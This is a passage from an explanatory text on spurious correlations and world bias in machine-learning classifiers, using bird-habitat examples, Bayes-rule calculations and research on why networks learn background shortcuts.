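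When some errors are worse than others, the body rule can be the better choice even if the association is strong. At 95%, the two rules disagree on 1,850 of the 10,000 birds. The habitat rule classifies 1,425 of these correctly, all typical, and the body rule classifies the other 425 correctly, all atypical. If all mistakes are equally bad, the habitat rule is better. The body rule is better if missing an atypical bird is more than about 3.4 times as bad as missing a typical one (1,425 divided by 425). A project that looks for escaped, invasive or stray birds will easily pass that threshold, because the birds it needs to find are atypical.

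The naturalists' website iNaturalist uses one location model for both purposes. According to iNaturalist's *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?*, users who upload a photograph see by default only species that look similar and that the model predicts for the area. If there are none, the site suggests species based on looks alone. This works well for ordinary sightings, but if a stray animal had a local lookalike, the default list would omit its correct name.

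The site also uses the model to flag records that do not fit their location. Most of these may have the wrong place or name, but some are important, and iNaturalist's *Using the Geomodel to Highlight Unusual Observations* gives the example of a Joro spider in Boston. The model also flags Italian cave salamanders in Germany as unexpected, although more than 60 observations document an introduced population there. This error is tolerable because someone can check a flagged record in a few minutes. If the site deleted unexpected records automatically, the same error would erase an established population from its maps.

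### Rival definitions of "spurious"

Suppose a bird classifier is used at lakes and woods much like those in its training photographs, where 95% of the birds still appear against their usual background. Definitions in the literature differ on whether the correlation between habitat and species is spurious in this case.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, even if it is stable. Jiang and colleagues summarise this as a relationship that is either coincidental or caused by an outside variable. Bell and Wang give the example of the range of the tides, which correlates with the brightness of the night because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the sky, so the correlation is spurious, but it is stable enough that someone could use it to make decent predictions.

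On the causal graph by Steinmann and colleagues, the habitat correlation also comes from a common cause, the bird's characteristics, so it is spurious even if it never changes. On a second graph, where "waterbird" is just a name for those characteristics, the class influences the habitat, so the correlation is causal. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of dog breeds in different landscapes, defines a non-causal feature as one that often occurs with a class but neither causes it nor results from it. Habitat would not count as non-causal on the second graph, because there it results from the class.

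Jiang and colleagues' definition requires a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the class. It therefore does not cover a lasting correlation with habitat, because habitat continues to predict the class. The same problem arises when Lynch and colleagues write that backgrounds correlate with class labels but are "by definition, not predictive of them".

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* defines a spurious correlation as a co-occurrence that exists during development but not in deployment, when the model is in use. By this definition, the correlation between ducks and water is not spurious at the familiar lakes, but it would become spurious if someone installed the same model in a city whose ducks live in car parks. The definition usefully ties the word to actual failures, but it treats co-occurrence as either present or absent, which leaves unclear whether an association that weakens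 from 95% to 80% is spurious.

Under Steinmann and colleagues' definition, the correlation between species and habitat is spurious if habitat is irrelevant to the task. It is therefore spurious when the task is to name species from their bodies, even at lakes where it never causes errors, but legitimate when the task is to estimate species in a survey.

| A correlation is spurious if it is … | Is habitat spurious while the association lasts? |
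|---|---|
| Not causal | Yes if habitat and class only share a cause; no if the class itself determines the habitat |
| Between the class and a non-predictive attribute | No |
| Present in development but absent in deployment | No |
| Between the target and an irrelevant feature | Yes for species naming, no for the survey |

Eisenstein suggests a way to reconcile the causal definition with definitions based on change. Complex systems tend to consist of fairly independent parts, and a new setting usually changes only a few of them. For example, how often reviewers praise pizza can change easily without any real change in the meaning of "delicious". Correlations without a direct causal basis are therefore the most likely to fail. Habitat seems to be an intermediate case. A change of camera does not affect where ducks feed, but the gulls of Bristol show that a species' habits can differ considerably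 between colonies.

The relevance definition handles the three tasks best because it is the only one of the four in which the features that count as spurious depend on the task. But it doesn't define "relevant", so someone still has to decide which features are relevant to each task.

### What researchers mean by the word

Bell and Wang (*Big Data & Society*, 2026) examined how machine-learning papers explain what is wrong with spurious correlations. They searched Semantic Scholar for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers with a free PDF and at least one citation. From a random sample of 200, they kept 49 as relevant, then added 16 more from the bibliographies. They each coded these 65 papers independently, then compared their readings to agree on a set of categories. With a research assistant, they screened the other 513 papers and kept 222, for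 a total of 287.

They found four recurring justifications, which they call pragmatic frames. A paper could use more than one.

| Frame | Models should use only correlations that … | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | hold on unseen data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |

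Only 12 papers (4%) relied on causality, although statisticians define spurious correlation that way. Bell and Wang kept 25% of the papers in their random sample but 43% of the rest. That gap is much too large to be chance, so the second screening was probably more lenient. This could change the percentages by several points, but hardly enough to make causality a common criterion.

The frames can conflict over the same photograph. Under the generalizability frame, a developer has no reason to object to a model using habitat as a cue at lakes like those in the training data. The human-likeness frame might even favour it, since birdwatchers routinely use habitat, and Lynch and colleagues also note that people rely on context. The relevance frame rules habitat out if the task is to name the bird from its body. The harmfulness frame rarely applies to ducks and matters mostly for pictures of people.

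Bell and Wang's main complaint about relevance is that computer vision papers assume the foreground is relevant and the background is not, while "relevant" "unfortunately remains undefined". One of their examples is Waterbirds. Another is a paper that counts flowers as spurious in photographs of insects because a flower is not part of the insect, even though many insects spend their time on flowers.

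Their best illustration is a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection in which each image has one label out of 1,000. The label is "tench", a freshwater fish, but the picture shows a person posing with their catch. ImageNet has classes for "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but none for "angler" or "person", so only the fish's pixels are relevant and the person is background. If the list included "angler", the same person would be the object to recognise. What counts as foreground or background therefore depends on the choice of labels, which was made for reasons unrelated to this photograph.

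Bell and Wang find that researchers also rarely specify the new conditions to which a model should generalize. Even a phrase like "natural shift" could mean photographs from another city or from another continent. Researchers must have particular conditions in mind, because no model can work on every possible distribution. Every correlation fails in some distribution, so requiring complete generality would make all correlations spurious.

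### Is spuriousness a matter of opinion?

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness seems to be "in the eye of the beholder". One objection is that if a correlation is spurious whenever a developer dislikes it, the claim that a model relies on spurious correlations is not a finding about the model. Two laboratories could get the same results from the same classifier and reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong.

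It's true that somebody has to choose the task and that data alone can't settle the choice. Eisenstein likewise argues that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject. But once the developer has written down the target, the admissible features, the population of photographs and how serious each kind of error is, anyone can check whether the model does what it should. The two laboratories would then agree about how the classifier behaves, even though they disagree about the task.

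For species naming, the statement could be: "Name the species from the bird's body, in any surroundings, with errors in all surroundings counting equally." Veitch and colleagues derive a consequence of invariance that a tester can measure without editing a single picture. Where the class influences the image, as a species influences how the bird in a photograph looks, an invariant classifier's output has to be independent of the background among examples of the same class:

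f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

Here Y is the species, Z is the background, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". The model should recognise the same share of mallards in car parks as on lakes. A clear gap shows that the model is not invariant. Equal shares are weaker evidence that it is invariant, as Veitch and colleagues acknowledge, because the condition concerns groups of photographs, and changes in individual predictions could cancel out.

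For the survey, the statement could be "Give the most probable species in pictures from these 200 cameras next spring, with every error counting equally." The same gap between car parks and lakes would then not be a defect. The relevant test would compare the model with a version that ignores the habitat, to see which identifies more birds correctly in a random sample of pictures from those cameras.

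Stating the intended task before the test prevents a developer whose bird classifier fails in car parks from claiming afterwards that it was a survey model all along. It may also help to involve other people in writing the statement. Bell and Wang cite a proposal that parties with different interests, including a model's intended users, should define the conditions for testing it. A birdwatcher and a conservation agency may well disagree about how much a missed stray matters, and discussing that is more useful than arguing over the word "spurious".

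Even when the task is written down, it can be unclear whether a feature counts. Size is a feature of the bird's body, and one of the features that All About Birds teaches people to look for. But in a photograph taken from an unknown distance, the main clue to a duck's size may be the car tyre next to it. A rule against using background pixels would exclude the tyre, while a rule against using habitat would allow a classifier to use it to judge the duck's size, but not to infer that the duck is in a car park. The replacement question doesn't settle the matter either, because replacing the tyre with a much larger one changes how big the duck appears.

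## World bias, or true patterns that a model should not repeat

A world bias is a real-world pattern that accurate data reflect but developers do not want a model to repeat. The link between ducks and water is an example when the task is to identify birds by their bodies. Most of the literature behind the term is about people, however, where the usual objection is that repeating the pattern does harm.

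### Where the term comes from

Steinmann and colleagues' *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions in passing that naturally occurring but unwanted correlations are sometimes called "world bias". It cites Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2021) for the term, but that paper doesn't use it. The closest wording there is "real-world biases", in a passage about what language software picks up from old texts. Suresh and Guttag's own term is "historical bias", which *Navigating Shortcuts* also uses, with the same citation, in a later passage on fairness.

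The definition of historical bias changed between two versions of the framework. In the earlier one, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), Suresh and Guttag define it as a mismatch between the state of the world and the values or objectives a model is meant to carry. It exists even with perfect sampling, and it leads to outcomes "that are not wanted". In the 2021 version, the outcomes must be harmful.

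A classifier that labels a woodpecker beside a lake as a waterbird misses its objective, but it hardly harms anyone. The correlation between birds and habitat therefore fits the 2019 definition quite well and the 2021 definition, which Steinmann and colleagues cite, rather badly. In 2021 Suresh and Guttag also write that recognising historical bias requires an understanding of how oppression has worked in a field, and oppression plays no part in most correlations between birds and habitats.

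Other authors come closer to the phrase, but by "world" they also mean society. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, have a section called "A Biased World" and treat "bias of the world" as another name for historical bias. *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) uses "A Biased World" for bias from society's perceptions and beliefs. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) keeps the term "historical bias" and applies it to existing "socio-technical issues". Suresh and Guttag relate historical bias to the older idea of "preexisting bias", which Friedman and Nissenbaum described in 1996.

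Hellström and colleagues discuss one case that closely resembles the ducks. If every picture of a snowmobile in a data set also shows snow, a model may use the snow to recognise snowmobiles and then fail on one parked indoors. They classify this as sampling bias, although snowmobiles really are mostly found on snow. So even a paper meant to sort the meanings of "bias" has no clear category for correlations that come from habitat.

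### Historical bias among seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag developed their framework because they found the term "biased data" too vague to help fix a problem. In their example, a medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, so she adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her co-worker's model, which learned from human ratings to predict how suitable job applicants are, scores women lower. He also adds data on many more women, but nothing changes because the new ratings come from the same kind of judgement as the old ones.

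The 2021 version names seven sources of harm, which can overlap. Most of its examples are about people, but the scheme also works for birds:

| Source of harm | What goes wrong | A possible case with birds |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world itself contains the unwanted pattern | Ducks live on water |
| Representation bias | The data contain too little of some group | Few photographs of ducks in towns |
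| Measurement bias | A label or feature is a poor stand-in for the real thing | Volunteers label blurred birds by their habitat |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that need different treatment | One survey model for gull colonies with different habits |
| Learning bias | A modelling choice widens the gaps between groups | Training on average loss neglects rare backgrounds |
| Evaluation bias | The test data do not represent the model's users | Lakeside test pictures for a model used in cities |
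| Deployment bias | People use the model for something else | A survey model used to search for strays |

Suresh and Guttag also write the scheme as a chain of functions. Let X_N and Y_N be the true features and labels of a population of N members. A sampling function s picks n of them, and two more functions, r and t, turn the true features and labels into the measurements a model receives. Historical bias is already in X_N and Y_N, so collecting more data through the same s will probably not remove it.

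The 2021 version adds a remedy, which is to design s to over-sample some cases and under-sample others. This works by making the data less representative of the world. For birds, it would mean collecting images of ducks in car parks until they are as common in the data as images of ducks on lakes.

Suresh and Guttag point out that even a model trained on a perfect sample will probably be less reliable for a group that makes up 5% of the true distribution, because it has less data on that group. Their 2021 example is pregnant people in a medical data set of adults aged 18 to 40.

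Atypical photographs are such a group when the association strength is 95%. Among 10,000 faithfully sampled bird photographs, about 500 would be atypical. Spread evenly over 200 species, that is two or three per species, which is very few for learning what a duck looks like on tarmac. Scarcity eases as the data set grows, and a million photographs would include 250 atypical ones per species. Scarcity may be the only problem with the data on the pregnant patients, but atypical photographs also have backgrounds associated with the wrong class.

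Suresh and Guttag call this problem representation bias. Steinmann and colleagues list representation bias among the distortions that sampling introduces, but the sampling in this example is perfect. Because the two classifications differ, describing the problem is safer than relying on the label.

### Chief executives and abusive comments

In 2018, women led 5% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should reflect that percentage. If it did, a page of 20 pictures would show one woman. They answer that a group including the people affected should weigh the harm such a page could do, and may decide not to match the data even if the data reflect the world perfectly. They report that Google had changed its results to show a higher proportion of women.

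Accuracy can't settle this question, because no single picture is the correct answer to the search, and every man on the page may really be a chief executive. The objection is that the results as a whole reinforce a stereotype. Suresh and Guttag call this representational harm, as opposed to allocative harm, where people lose an opportunity or a resource such as a loan. Bell and Wang raise the same question about programs that generate pictures from text. If "nurse" produces mostly women and "CEO" mostly men in suits, the output matches stable facts about the world, but critics can still fairly object to it.

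Bell and Wang's other main example does involve right and wrong answers. Programs that detect toxic comments learn from real comments, and minority groups do receive a lot of online abuse, so a mention of such a group is evidence that a comment is abusive. A program that uses this evidence will also penalise harmless mentions.

Suppose 30% of the comments that mention a certain group are abusive, compared with 5% of all other comments. Consider an ambiguous comment whose other words are four times as likely in an abusive comment as in a harmless one. By Bayes' rule, it has a 63% chance of being abusive if it mentions the group and a 17% chance if it doesn't. A program that deletes comments that are probably abusive would delete it in the first case and keep it in the second.

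This is the same reasoning that led to the blurred mallard in the car park being labelled a pigeon, and it is just as sound on average. But 37% of the deleted comments of this kind would be harmless, and many of their writers would presumably belong to the group the program is supposed to protect. Bell and Wang cite a study in which toxicity detectors often rated neutral words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic.

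They call the correlation between group mentions and abuse "non-spurious" because it is true and stable. Under Steinmann and colleagues' definition, it would be spurious if mentioning a group isn't part of what makes a comment abusive. That condition seems to hold for most comments, though an attack on a group has to refer to the group somehow.

The harm is less clear in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. In it, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, and models trained to classify hair colour tend to use gender as a cue. Researchers treat this correlation as spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, but Bell and Wang doubt that it does much representational harm.

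### The world as it is and as it should be

Hellström and colleagues use the example of a bank to show that the same pattern can be wanted in one model and unwanted in another. If the bank's past loan decisions were biased, a model that predicts whether the bank will accept an application should reproduce the bias, or its predictions will be wrong, but a model that advises the bank on whom to accept should not. In their terms, the first model describes "the world as it is" and the second "the world as it should be".

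They also show that a common fairness test can miss the difference. The test requires a model to make errors equally often in two groups, A = 0 and A = 1:

P(Ŷ ≠ y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ ≠ y | A = 1)

Here Ŷ is the model's answer and y is the answer on record. Suppose the bank accepted 60% of men and 40% of equally creditworthy women. A model that copies these decisions exactly makes no errors in either group when measured against y, so it passes even though it is exactly as biased as the bank.

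Another test, demographic parity, requires the model to accept the same share of both groups. The copying model fails it because it accepts 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Hellström and colleagues point out that this test is based on an ideal world in which acceptance doesn't depend on the group. That ideal isn't always attractive. For example, they doubt anyone would want to equalise arrest rates for violent crime between men and women, since men are strongly over-represented.

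Instead of choosing between "is" and "should be", the bank could change the target and predict who will repay rather than whom its staff would accept. Repayment is also a fact about the world, so the bank would not need to imagine an ideal one. It would still have to ask whether past discrimination had affected people's ability to repay, and it would have no repayment records for the applicants it rejected.

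Better data quality doesn't make the choice any easier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a tool that Amazon built between 2014 and 2017 to rate job applicants from one to five. It learned from ten years of the company's hiring, mostly of men, and marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" or the names of two women's colleges. When Amazon removed such terms, the model used other stand-ins for gender, and the company abandoned the project. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that no quality programme corrects such data "because the data is not wrong". They list reweighting the examples as one remedy, and note that this involves a judgement about how the world should have been.

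The same goes for bird photographs. A developer could correct every label, delete every duplicate and check every location, and the photographs would still show ducks on water. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly distinguishes statistical bias, which cleaner data or better methods can often reduce, from historical bias, which may call for politically difficult changes.

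However, whether data are "not wrong" depends on what they are supposed to measure. Amazon's records were presumably accurate about whom the company hired, but they may have been a poor measure of who would have done the job well. If so, the tool is also a case of measurement bias, like the co-worker's applicant ratings. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) warns that different types of bias can leave very similar traces in data, so identifying the type depends on prior assumptions. The ducks are a clearer case, because nobody disputes that "waterbird" is the right label for a duck on a lake.

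### Should one word cover both cases?

The best argument for using the same word for both cases is that the technical problem is much the same. Steinmann and colleagues write that the reasons for not wanting a model to reflect a pattern may differ, but that the technical differences are small and that methods developed for one case can help with the other.

One example is a score, described by Hellström and colleagues, that measures how strongly cooking goes with women in a data set. It is the number of times cooking occurs with women, divided by the number of times it occurs with women or men. A score above one half counts as bias. In Waterbirds, water occurs 1,057 times with waterbirds and 184 times with landbirds, so its score for waterbirds is 0.85. Like association strength, the score can mislead when one group is much more common than the other.

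But a developer should handle the two cases differently. Habitat is unwanted because it does not identify the bird, and the developer can decide that by writing down the task. A developer cannot settle alone whether a search page does harm. A test set with equal numbers of ducks on lakes and in car parks is only used to measure the model and implies no view about where ducks ought to live, whereas a search page with more women reflects a view about what people should see.

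Models that make predictions about people can also change the patterns they learn from. Suresh and Guttag describe machine learning as a cycle in which decisions based on models affect the world, and therefore the data collected later. If a hiring tool rejects women, next year's hiring records will contain fewer of them. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a proof that a predictive-policing model can become biased even if it starts unbiased, because it trains on arrests that its own predictions led to. A bird classifier may fill a database with errors, but those errors don't change where ducks live.

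"Bias" is also an awkward word for the duck example. Hellström and colleagues note that in law it means judgement based on prejudice, while in machine learning it can mean the built-in preferences that a program needs to learn anything. A reader who sees "world bias" in a paper about birds could easily think something is wrong with the world or the data.

It seems reasonable to keep "world bias" as a loose name for what the cases share, as long as anyone who uses it also says why the pattern is unwanted. The reason determines how to test the model. For birds, a tester can compare accuracy across backgrounds. The test for comments is nearly the same, and compares how often the program deletes harmless comments that mention a group with how often it deletes harmless comments that don't. The search page has no correct answers to count, so no such test exists, and somebody has to propose a proportion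 of women and defend it.

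## Why classifiers learn to use the background

As long as birds and scenery are linked as they were in the training photographs, the background is evidence about the class, and a classifier that ignores it makes more errors than it has to. Relying on the background therefore isn't necessarily a fault of training. But trained networks often rely on it more than this justifies, and researchers have several competing explanations.

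### The best rule while the world stays the same

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence under one class divided by its probability under the other. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and the association strength is 90% in both classes. Water then appears behind 90% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds, so a water background has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.10 = 9 in favour of "waterbird". A land background has the same ratio in favour of "landbird".

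Suppose also that half the photographs are clear and half are blurred. Classifying by the body alone is correct for 98% of the clear photographs and 70% of the blurred ones. The body's likelihood ratio is therefore 0.98 / 0.02 = 49 in a clear photograph and 0.70 / 0.30 ≈ 2.3 in a blurred one.

Finally, suppose that body and background are independent given the class. A waterbird on land then looks just as much like a waterbird as one on water does, and its photograph is no more likely to be blurred. Likelihood ratios from independent evidence multiply, so Bayes' rule becomes

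odds of "waterbird" = prior odds × body's ratio × background's ratio

The prior odds are 1 because the classes are equally common. When body and background point to the same class, there is nothing to decide. The interesting case is a conflict, such as a bird that looks like a landbird but is on water:

| Photograph | Body's ratio for "landbird" | Background's ratio for "waterbird" | Combined odds | Best answer |
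|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 49 | 9 | 49 / 9 ≈ 5.4 to 1 for "landbird" | Go by the body |
| Blurred | 2.3 | 9 | 9 / 2.3 ≈ 3.9 to 1 for "waterbird" | Go by the background |

The best rule therefore uses the body in clear photographs and the background in blurred ones. Its accuracy, compared with that of a rule that uses only the body, is

best rule: 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 90% = 94%

body alone: 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 70% = 84%

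No other rule based on the same evidence scores higher than 94%. The price is its accuracy on atypical photographs. There the background always points to the wrong class, so the best rule gets every blurred photograph wrong:

best rule, atypical photographs: 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 0% = 49%

The body rule still scores 84% on them, because the body is equally informative on every background. If habitat becomes independent of class, the background is right only half the time, and the rule that used to be best falls behind overall:

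old best rule, habitat independent of class: 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 50% = 74%

The body rule again stays at 84%. The two rules are equally accurate when 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × s = 0.84, where s is the association strength, which gives s = 0.70. This equals the accuracy of the body in blurred photographs because the two rules differ only on those.

Low accuracy on atypical photographs is therefore weak evidence that training went wrong. The best possible rule scores 49% on them here, below the 60.0% that the standard network scored in its worst group on Waterbirds. To show that a network relies too much on the background, a researcher has to compare it with the best rule for the same data.

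Waterbirds also differs from this example in the kind of task it poses. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, distinguish tasks where the best rule uses the shortcut from "perception tasks", where a stable feature fully determines the label. They classify Waterbirds as a perception task because the bird's body determines the label. The body's likelihood ratio is then infinite, so the background adds no information and the best rule ignores it. Networks trained on Waterbirds use the background anyway, so the argument from optimality cannot be the whole explanation.

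*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1988 study by Landau and colleagues which found that people define and classify solid objects by shape. Networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on texture instead. This comparison concerns the object itself, so it doesn't show how much a fitting scene helps people identify a blurred object. The Cornell Lab advises birdwatchers to start from habitat but let a good view of the bird overrule it. This is close to the best rule above, but it is advice, not a measurement of what people do.

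### Simple cues come first

If a cue is easy for a network to extract, it lowers the average loss from the first steps of training. Water is probably such a cue because a network can recognise it from colour and texture over a large area, whereas a webbed foot is small and looks different depending on the bird's pose.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) gives an extreme example of networks using only the simplest feature. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a small colour photograph, and both parts indicated the class. All the networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and replacing the photograph with one from the other class made no difference. Yet a network trained on the photographs alone classified 95.4% of them correctly. In another test with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, networks again used only the simple one.

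The digit predicted the class perfectly, so a network that had found it had little left to learn. Because backgrounds are less reliable, Hermann and colleagues varied a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right class) separately from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data from two hidden features, calculated the best possible classifier, and measured how much more a trained network relied on the more available feature than the best classifier did. Accuracy on atypical photographs cannot provide this comparison.

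When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, the networks relied too much on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied on the more available feature even if it was less predictive. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and more layers made it stronger.

Hermann and colleagues then drew the two features as a coloured circle and a coloured square. A standard image network, ResNet-18, relied too much on whichever shape was larger, even when its colour was less predictive. They suggest that backgrounds may dominate for the same reason, since a background usually covers more of the picture than the object does. These shapes are much simpler than natural backgrounds, but the result shows that area alone can make a network rely too much on a feature.

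LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved how a simple cue can crowd out a harder one. Their inputs are lists of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The class depends on whether the first two numbers differ, so neither is informative without the other. The third number simply matches the class in most examples, much as the background does. A network with one hidden layer then goes through three phases:

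1. In a very short first phase, the signs of the weights line up so that every hidden unit uses the third number in the helpful direction.
2. The weights on the third number grow exponentially. Those on the informative pair grow too, but from a much smaller start.
3. The network now classifies the typical examples confidently, so they contribute almost nothing to further changes. This slows the growth of the shortcut, but it also nearly stops the network from learning the pair.

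As *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% on typical examples and 0% on atypical ones. This happens even when the training set would be about large enough to learn the pair if there were no shortcut.

The proof requires the share of atypical examples, λ, to shrink towards zero as *d* grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar give a simplified calculation for a single hidden unit. The shortcut's contribution to the output first grows to

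γ* = ln[(1 − λ) / λ]

This is the logarithm of the background's likelihood ratio. With 10% atypical examples it is ln 9 ≈ 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence, exactly what the background alone justifies. After that, the harder signal grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ*

R is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are atypical, 0.28 at 5% and 0.09 at 1%. In this calculation, a stronger association delays learning of the harder signal but never prevents it. In the simulations, however, the signal stayed suppressed in a run with 10% atypical examples, while with large enough shares some units learned it after about 500 steps.

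*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for which feature a network learns faster at the start of training. The spurious feature comes first if

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and the relevant feature and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature fits the class. At 90% the factor 2α − 1 is 0.8, so a background has to be more than 1.25 times as strong a signal as the body.

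Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found that a network can start learning the relevant feature, such as a bird, while it is still learning a spurious one, such as the background. They trained small networks on artificial tasks in which they could set the complexity of both features. The networks took longer to learn the relevant feature when the spurious one was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. Correlation had little effect up to a certain level, beyond which the delay grew steeply. Even at a correlation of 99%, networks given unlimited new examples eventually learned the relevant feature perfectly, but they also kept the spurious one in a largely separate set of units. With limited data, the delay led to worse final performance.

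This fits the result for the joined images, where the networks never used the photograph. The digit always predicted the correct label in those images, so no training example penalised a network for relying on it. In the tasks of Qiu and colleagues, at least 1% of the examples penalised a network for relying on the spurious feature.

How strongly a network prefers simple cues depends on the training method as well as the data. On a similar artificial task, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent relied heavily on the simple spurious feature, while those trained with Adam, which scales the steps for each parameter separately, made more use of the relevant one. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that taking larger steps makes networks more robust to spurious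 correlations.

### More photographs can help, then hurt

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, connect simplicity with the amount of training data. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections for whatever the rule fails to predict:

total length = bits for the rule + N × average bits of correction per example

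With few examples, the cost of the rule dominates and a simple rule gives the shortest description. With many, a complicated but more accurate rule pays for itself. Some invented numbers show how this works:

| Rule | Bits for the rule | Correction per photograph | Shortest description when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 100 | 0.5 bits | below 5,000 |
| Body only | 2,100 | 0.1 bits | 5,000 to 100,000 |
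| Body and surroundings combined | 12,100 | 0 bits | above 100,000 |

The first change is the usual benefit of more data. The second occurs because, with enough examples, a classifier learns the most accurate rule, and that rule uses the background as long as the relationship between objects and backgrounds stays the same.

Marty and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits that a network had to classify as low or high. In one version, the digit's colour was a simple but unreliable cue. In another, small watermarks were highly reliable, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to the digit's shape in the first version, and from shape to watermarks in the second. Across many settings, the predicted and observed training-set sizes at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976.

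For birds, the middle range may be narrower than the theory suggests, because water is easier to learn than the watermarks were. The watermarks made the combined rule hard to learn, but a network that already recognises bodies can add a water background with little extra learning. Marty and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory compares rules based on entirely separate features, whereas real networks blend them.

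### When the relevant feature is noisier

In the worked example, the background wins in blurred photographs because the body is the less reliable cue there. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, derive a continuous version of this for a model that predicts a number. If η²_core is the variance of the noise in the relevant feature and η²_spu that in the spurious one, the training loss is lowest when the relevant feature receives the share

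α = η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu)

If the relevant feature has twice the noise variance of the spurious one, its share is one third.

Another experiment tested the effect on joined images similar to those with digits and photographs. A network that already had general visual features was first trained on data with a spurious correlation. Then only its last layer was refitted on data without one, to measure how much of the relevant feature was still available inside the network. The first training step improved the result when the relevant feature was less noisy than the spurious one, and worsened it when the relevant feature was noisier.

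But Ye and colleagues put the noise in Waterbirds at 0% for the body and 5% for the background. With those values, α is 1 and the best mixture doesn't use the background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, had already raised the general objection that explanations based on noise fail when the relevant feature fully predicts the class, since networks use the background in such tasks too.

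The objection is right about the finished task but may be too strict about training. A network that is still learning to recognise birds gets many bodies wrong, even in sharp photographs, so the body is a noisy cue for it and the background can easily be a better one. But this noise arises because the body is hard to learn, which makes the explanation hard to distinguish from the one about simple cues.

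### Models large enough to memorise the exceptions

In 2020 much of the discussion turned to overparameterised models, which have more than enough parameters to fit every training example. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size on two image collections. They gave each combination of class and background (hair colour and gender for CelebA's faces) equal total weight in training, which should discourage shortcuts.

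| Data | Best smaller model: error in worst group | Models that fit all training examples: error in worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| CelebA | 25.6% | above 60% for the largest |
| Artificial data | 28.5% | about 55% |

Average error moved in the opposite direction and fell as models grew.

Their explanation is that training tends towards solutions with small weights, and memorising examples makes the weights larger. A large model can fit everything by using the spurious feature and memorising the exceptions, or by using the relevant feature and memorising the cases where that feature is too noisy. Training favours whichever requires less memorisation. Of the 10,000 photographs in the worked example, a model would have to memorise 1,000 if it used only the background and 1,600 if it used only the body.

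The artificial data supported this account. Increasing model size did harm only when the atypical examples were rare and the relevant feature was noisier than the spurious one. When typical and atypical examples were equally common, larger models did better in the worst group too. Sagawa and colleagues also proved that a large enough model can misclassify at least two thirds of its worst group, but their proof covers only data in which at least 99.95% of the examples are typical.

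These results come from training that gives the groups equal weight. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every model size, so size cannot be the basic reason that ordinary classifiers use backgrounds.

Nagarajan and colleagues used deliberately easy tasks to study why classifiers learn to use the background. Their simplest task has two inputs, one for the body and one for the background, each with two possible values, so the examples fall on the four corners of a rectangle. The classifier with the widest margin, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples, separates them by body alone. This holds however rare the unusual pairings of body and background are, as long as each occurs at least once. So a strong correlation isn't enough to produce a shortcut, and the researchers identified two mechanisms by which other properties of real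 data contribute.

One is geometric. In real image collections, separating more examples takes larger weights, perhaps because larger sets contain harder cases. A classifier can save weight by using the background for the many typical examples and the body only for the few atypical ones. Let *r* be the size of the weights needed to separate the atypical examples by body, divided by the size needed to separate all examples that way. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the weight on the background, *w*, then satisfies

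1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

If *r* is 1/16, *w* is at least 0.5. If *r* is close to 1, *w* has to be close to zero.

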